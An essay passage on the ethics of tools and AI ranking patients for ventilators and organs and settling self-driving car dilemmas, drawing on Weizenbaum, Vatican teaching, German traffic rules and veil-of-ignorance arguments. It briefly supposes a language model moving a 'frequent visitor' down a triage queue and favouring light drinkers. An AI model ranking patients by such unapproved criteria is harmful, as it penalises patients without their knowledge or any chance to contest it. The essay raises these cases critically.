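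Weizenbaum separated deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. On this view a computer may calculate a MELD score, but people must choose how much urgency should count. His colleague John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question obscene, because he thought a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

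His argument rests on what certain kinds of work require and doesn't need the claim that tools have a proper purpose. It is therefore a stronger objection to an automated message telling a family that there will be no ventilator than to the arithmetic that produced the ranking.

### Treatment decisions and the Vatican

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on AI that Pope Francis approved, applies this principle to hospitals, stating that decisions about patients' treatment must remain with people and "should never be delegated to AI". It also rejects using AI to determine who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency".

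These two sentences don't fit together easily. If nobody may ever delegate a treatment decision, a separate objection to delegating it on economic grounds is unnecessary. The narrower objection would rule out a machine that ranked patients by cost per QALY, but perhaps not one that ranked them by need. The document also quotes a warning against "penalizing the most fragile", which is hard to apply in triage. The most fragile patient may be the one who will die soonest without treatment or the one whom treatment is least likely to save, and a rule that favours the first will often put the second last.

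In October 2025 the Pontifical Academy for Life and a federation of Catholic doctors' associations repeated the ban on delegation in a statement published by the Vatican (2025). But the statement allows AI to help with "risk stratification", or sorting patients by risk. In a hospital that treats the highest-risk patients first, this sorting comes close to ranking patients for treatment.

Pope Leo XIV goes further in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), writing that every technical tool embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises. A system that treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people without any possibility of appeal, is not merely a tool "to be used well", because its criteria already violate human dignity. A hospital therefore could not defend such a system by promising to use it carefully.

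Leo returned to the subject twice that year. In August, in *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, Leo XIV (2026) called it a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". On 30 October he told a meeting of AI scientists that "machines are tools, not persons" and that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. His examples were target lists and border databases. He then asked only that decisions affecting life and freedom stay under effective human oversight. This is a weaker demand, because a person can oversee a decision that a machine makes.

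Passages in the encyclical support three different principles. The strictest is that a tool may never rank people for life-saving care. Leo forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, and refusing someone the last ventilator is irreversible, but that sentence is in a chapter about war. A more permissive principle is that a tool may rank people only by a rule that those affected, or their representatives, have set and can change. Leo comes close to this when he objects to a few people determining the morality of AI and asks that communities be able to make choices and corrections. His remark about treating lives as less worthy suggests a third principle, that a tool may rank people by need or benefit but never by worth.

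He doesn't say which of these should govern a hospital. In an interview with Christian for *Pope Leo encyclical on AI shows need for humanity in healthcare*, the Catholic medical ethicist Daniel Daly said that outside the section on war, the encyclical offers no ready-made solutions and does not go deeply into healthcare.

### A ban on all ranking

To enforce a complete ban on tools that select among patients in an emergency department, someone would first have to define "tool". The Emergency Severity Index, which nurses use to triage patients, fits on a printed chart. If the chart counts as a tool, the department would have to go back to treating patients in order of arrival or by each nurse's impression. If the ban permits the chart because a nurse reads it, it should also permit software that applies the same chart and shows a nurse the result, which would leave very little of the ban.

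If tools were banned from ranking patients for organs, people would still have to choose among them. Thousands of patients may be possible matches for one kidney, which stays usable for only a day or two, so a coordinator without a computed list could not consider most of them. American staff who skipped the list often did not compare patients at all. The patients they passed over still lost their place, and were much less likely to find out why.

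The ban on selecting among people is far easier to keep when a self-driving car is about to crash than when organs are allocated. In June 2017, the German commission on automated driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, gave the transport ministry 20 rules. Under one of them, true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, cannot be settled in advance by programming because they depend too much on the actual situation. A car that simply brakes hard in its own lane complies with this rule without ranking anyone. It may sometimes kill more people than a more sophisticated car would, but such dilemmas are rare, whereas organs run short every day.

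Even so, a car can't avoid dividing risk between people. When it passes between a cyclist and a lorry, every extra 20 centimetres it gives the cyclist puts its passengers 20 centimetres closer to the lorry. The software needs some rule for this and uses it on every trip.

### A rule that people have set and can change

The people in an emergency waiting room change by the hour and some are unconscious, so they need representatives to draft a rule for them. In the Western Cape's dialysis programme, patients and laypeople helped to write the rule. A hospital could similarly submit its triage scale to a patients' council. A language model that sorts the queue without a rule cannot meet this requirement, because the council would have nothing to approve or amend.

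Among organ lists, the American lung score comes closest to this principle, because the public had a say in its aims and the board can revise the weights. But the board overrode its own lung committee on the points for distance, and it isn't obvious which of the two represented the patients. Patient groups were still objecting to the British liver score's five-year limit ten years after the first warning, which shows that the power to change a rule can be harder to get than a chance to comment on it.

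This principle rules out letting a car's buyer make the choice. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor imagined a dial that let passengers set how far the car should favour their own lives over other people's. Pedestrians, who may also die, would have no say in the setting. A parliament represents both groups. In 2021, the German parliament added the commission's ban on weighing people by their personal features to the Road Traffic Act.

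Under this approach, a community can still choose a bad rule, as Harris pointed out about the Moral Machine. The content of the rule therefore needs some limit, even when the vote is fair.

### Need and benefit but not worth

The obvious limit is a ban on selecting people by worth, the practice that discredited the Seattle committee. In an emergency queue, the Emergency Severity Index complies with this ban because it ranks patients by how ill they are and what resources they need. A language model that moves a sick patient down the queue after reading that she is a "frequent visitor" may violate it, even though nobody told the model to consider her worth.

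"Only by need or benefit" is a stricter rule than "never by worth", and on an organ list the difference affects many reasonable criteria. In the current American lung score, expected survival with and without a transplant accounts for only about 47 of the 100 points. The points for being hard to match could count as a kind of need, which brings the total to about 61. The rest are for youth, past donation and a short distance from the donor, none of which measures the patient's need, benefit or worth. A strict reading of the principle would remove almost 40% of the score, including the priority for children. It seems better to forbid judgements of worth explicitly and require a public reason for every other criterion.

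When a crash is unavoidable, the German commission's ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features, including age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids setting victims off against one another. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from a given impact, so a car built to minimise deaths would steer towards the younger person. The rule forbids this too, even though the choice would be based on benefit rather than on either person's worth.

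A hospital can't apply the German rule, because urgency and expected benefit depend on a patient's physical constitution. If it had to ignore physical constitution, it could offer A, B and C only a queue or a lottery. The rule makes more sense on the road, where the car endangers someone who would otherwise be safe. The commission recognized this, adding that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

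Even on the road, the list of personal features leaves gaps. In 2014 the philosopher Patrick Lin asked what a car should do if it must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet makes it most likely that nobody dies, but it punishes him for being careful. The ban doesn't clearly cover this choice, because wearing a helmet isn't a matter of age, sex or constitution.

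### Choosing without knowing your place

The main objection to the whole principle is that, when there isn't enough treatment, a tool can serve people by selecting among them. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a fair way to compare social arrangements is to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in them. Suppose that *n* patients need treatment, and that under some rule their chances of survival are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. A person who is equally likely to be any of them has a chance of

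(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The sum in brackets is the expected number of survivors. Since *n* is the same under every rule, the rule that saves the most patients also gives this person the best odds.

In the ventilator case, someone who didn't know whether they were A, B or C would have a 47% chance of survival if the machine went to the patient who would gain most from it, compared with 39% under a lottery and 32% under the queue, which favours B. Even if they turn out to be A and go without, ranking by gain has still benefited them, because it gave them better odds than the alternatives before anyone fell ill. This is a powerful argument against a complete ban, and it gives a sense in which a waiting list can serve "every citizen".

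The argument doesn't settle which rule to use, though. If the person cares about years of life rather than just survival, their life expectancy is 12.1 years when A gets the machine and 11.2 when C does. The argument does weigh against selecting people by worth, because putting executives before homeless people doesn't improve the odds of someone who might be either.

People can reason this way when researchers ask them to. Karen Huang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a younger or an older patient should get the last ventilator. Some participants first had to imagine that they were equally likely to be either patient. In an online study of 414 people and a repeat with 1,276, those participants were more likely to favour saving the younger patient. Older participants otherwise opposed favouring the young, but supported it after this exercise.

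The German commission considered a similar argument. It thought that programming a car to reduce the number of victims might be defensible if this lowered everyone's risk equally before any accident. It compared this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But it would not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several once an emergency has arisen.

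### People who never agreed

The agreement in Harsanyi's argument is hypothetical. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, but that doesn't entitle a buyer to take it for $100 on Wednesday. Patient A can make the same argument about a ventilator that she would have agreed, when healthy, to give up.

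Dworkin's point about consent is correct, but even without consent the argument can show that a rule treats people impartially, which is a reason to propose it. A hospital still has to ask its patients or their representatives before it can say the patients *accepted* the rule.

A more serious problem is that some people already know they will lose. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill and there are 500 ventilators. For 900 of them, a ventilator raises the chance of survival by 60 percentage points. For the other 100, who have had a lung disease for years, it raises the chance by 30 points. If the hospital chooses by gain, all 500 machines go to the larger group and save 300 people. A lottery saves 285. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would prefer choosing by gain, because it would raise their chance of survival by 30 points rather than 28.5. But people with lung disease know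 which group they are in. The lottery adds 15 points to their chance of survival, and choosing by gain adds nothing.

The disabled people who went to Germany's Constitutional Court were in much this position. Anyone who tells them to imagine they might have been healthy is asking them to set aside the fact that puts them at risk. John Rawls, who made the "veil of ignorance" famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought people behind it would pay most attention to the worst position they might end up in. He was writing about the basic institutions of society, not about hospitals, but his reasoning seems to favour the lottery here.

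If both groups were represented, they might agree on a compromise. Reserving 20 ventilators for people with lung disease would save 294 people, six fewer than choosing purely by gain, and no one would be excluded from the start. No calculation behind a veil of ignorance produces the number 20, so it would have to come from bargaining. That is a good reason to insist on a rule that the people affected can help set.

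### Whose tool it is

The argument from ignorance also depends on the tool applying the rule people would have chosen, but in practice the tool applies the rule its buyer wants. If a regulator publishes the survival rate of each hospital's ventilated patients, a hospital has a motive to buy software that picks B, even though picking C saves more lives.

Daly told Christian he had heard that insurers were using AI to deny hundreds of claims at once. An insurer could reply that refusing unnecessary care keeps premiums down for all its members, who might well prefer that if they didn't know who would fall ill. That could be a fair defence of a published limit on care, but it is a poor one for a target like the one STAT reported for nH Predict, because the members didn't know about it.

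Cars have the same problem, with the passenger as the buyer. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but would rather own one that protected its passengers. That October, *Car and Driver* quoted a Mercedes-Benz safety manager as saying that the company's cars would save the people inside. The company said he had been misquoted. A manufacturer that did protect its customers first would be giving them what they want.

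The encyclical describes the same danger on a larger scale. Leo warns that whoever controls the health data of entire peoples can decide, before anyone else, who will receive medicines. A country could then have a model that was trained on its citizens' records but faithfully served the model's owners.

### The people behind the word "tool"

A hospital that uses software to manage a waiting list can choose the software and stop using it, but the patients on the list can't. Calling the software a tool makes it easy to overlook that the hospital is its user and the patients are the people it is used on. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide that doesn't make coverage decisions. That description draws attention to the staff who read the forecast and away from the managers who reportedly told them to stay close to it.

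The word "tool" also has a good use. Leo told the scientists that machines are tools to argue against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which he said would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". If a machine is only a tool, somebody must be answerable for it, but the Stanford administrator blamed the vaccine algorithm itself.

Sometimes it is hard to identify who is responsible for a system's choices, even for those who want to. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that many programmers had built the largest military systems over so many years that nobody understood them any longer, and that the systems in effect had no authors. A language model is an extreme case, since nobody wrote down its preference for light drinkers over heavy ones. But a particular person still decided to let it rank patients, and signed that decision on a particular date.

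The third article of the French law of 1978 offered a practical answer by giving everyone the right to know, and to contest, the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them. Sarah Meredith was asking for roughly this when she tried to find out how the British liver score worked. A reply would have had to explain the five-year limit, and she could then have asked who chose it.
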